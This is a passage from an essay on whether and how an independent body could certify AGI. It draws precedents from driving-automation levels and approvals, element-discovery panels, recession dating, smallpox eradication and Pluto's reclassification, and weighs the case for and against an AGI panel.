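### Levels that makers assign themselves

Morris and colleagues hoped their levels of AGI would be as useful as the levels of driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering association, first published in 2014. The driving levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere without help.

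The manufacturer assigns the level of driving automation based on what it designed the feature to do. The levels don't measure how well the car drives, so a Level 4 car stays at Level 4 even if it crashes often. They have been very successful as a vocabulary for engineers, journalists and lawmakers, but they are nearly useless for finding out what a car can safely do.

A maker can also choose a level for its legal effects. Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's regulators that it was only Level 2. California requires permits to test cars at Level 3 and above on public roads, and companies with those permits must report their collisions. Tesla could describe the feature differently to customers and the state because nobody had to certify either description before the feature went on sale.

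In Europe and Japan, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a system that takes over the driving. Under a United Nations regulation adopted in 2020, the authorities examine the manufacturer's safety case and have the car tested. The first version covered only keeping the car in its lane at up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When the system signals the driver to take over, it must allow at least ten seconds for a response before it starts to stop the car. German regulators approved a Mercedes-Benz system under these rules in December 2021.

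The authorities decided whether the Mercedes could perform a specified task on a specified kind of road, without having to decide whether it was a self-driving car. They later extended the rules to higher speeds. This approach suits dangerous AI capabilities well, but it would be harder to apply to AGI, because generality means coping with tasks that nobody specified in advance.

### How AGI compares

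| Question | Was there agreement on what would count? | Who could check the evidence? | Did the ruling hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New elements | Yes, but not on what would prove it | Any laboratory with the right equipment | Yes, after years of negotiation over the first cases |
| Smallpox | Yes | Outside scientists who chose where to look | Yes |
| US recessions | Broadly | Anyone, from published statistics | Yes |
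| Clay problems | Yes | Any mathematician | Yes, in the one case so far |
| Pluto | No | Anyone | In everyday use, though the argument continues |
| Quantum computers | In outline | Government testers only | Too early to say |
| Approval of automated driving | Yes, for each function | The approval authority | Yes, in law |
| AGI | No | Mostly the developer | No appointed body has ruled |

Claims to have reached AGI lack both a definition to be judged against and the independent repetition that exposed the false claim to have discovered element 118. Physicists in Germany didn't need Berkeley's permission to repeat its experiment. Outsiders can rerun a test on an AI model only if they have access to it, and training a copy would take the developer's data and an enormous amount of money. The nearest substitute is for several independent teams to examine the same model, which still requires the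 developer's consent.

The element panels could exclude the claimants' staff because a few laboratories made all the claims and plenty of other nuclear physicists were available. A similar rule would be possible in AI, but it would remove many of the people who know how to test the models. The certification of smallpox eradication may be a better model, since the WHO's own experts organised the evidence and outsiders made the ruling.

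Waiting is the hardest condition to transfer to AI, because how long a certifier can wait depends on what follows from its ruling. The NBER typically takes seven months to announce a recession, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra in the same amount of time. A safety rule that depended on such a slow ruling would be worthless. A delay would do little harm to a historical or scientific verdict, though. A panel could rule in 2029 that a system released in 2026 had been an AGI. It could also use years of evidence about what Astra could do to test Greg Brockman's prediction that people would date AGI to about the time of that model.

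No organisation has the standing among AI researchers that the IAU has among astronomers. A new institution, such as the standards body Demis Hassabis proposed, would start with legal or commercial backing but still have to earn researchers' trust.

### Two ways to read the precedents

Supporters of a panel can point out that few of these bodies began with everything they needed. The first element panel wrote its criteria after the laboratories had made their claims, and the IAU voted on a definition because none existed. The NBER still has no fixed rule, but its dates have stood since 1978. Supporters can therefore argue that AGI doesn't need a perfect definition before anyone appoints a panel, because a competent panel would develop one by deciding cases and publishing its reasons, which later panels could build on.

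Sceptics can answer that the successful bodies ruled on concepts that people already shared. The laboratories that fought over element 105 agreed on what it was. Economists argue about whether a mild downturn is deep enough to be a recession, but almost all of them agree that a recession means the economy is shrinking. With AGI, people disagree about whether to measure economic value, the range of human abilities or the speed of learning.

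The sceptics better explain why these rulings convinced people. Where there was no shared concept, as with Pluto, the ruling changed how people used the word "planet" but did not settle the argument. Still, the sceptics prove less than they may think, because a certifier doesn't always have to convince people. Two companies that need to know when a payment ends only need a ruling they have both agreed to obey. The astronomers who ruled on Pluto in Prague produced a usable decision in eight days.

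The precedents also suggest starting with smaller questions. Regulators approved lane-keeping at low speed before anything more ambitious, and DARPA examines a design on paper before it tests hardware. An AI panel could begin by ruling on well-defined abilities, such as whether a model can break into a certain class of computer without help, and see whether a developer accepts a ruling that costs it money. The developer's response would be new evidence, because none of the bodies described here dealt with a party that had as much at stake as a leading AI developer.

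A new body that rules on AGI might not have long to build a reputation. The NBER had published its business-cycle dates for 32 years before the government began to publish them. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the site's harder AGI question to resolve in 2032.
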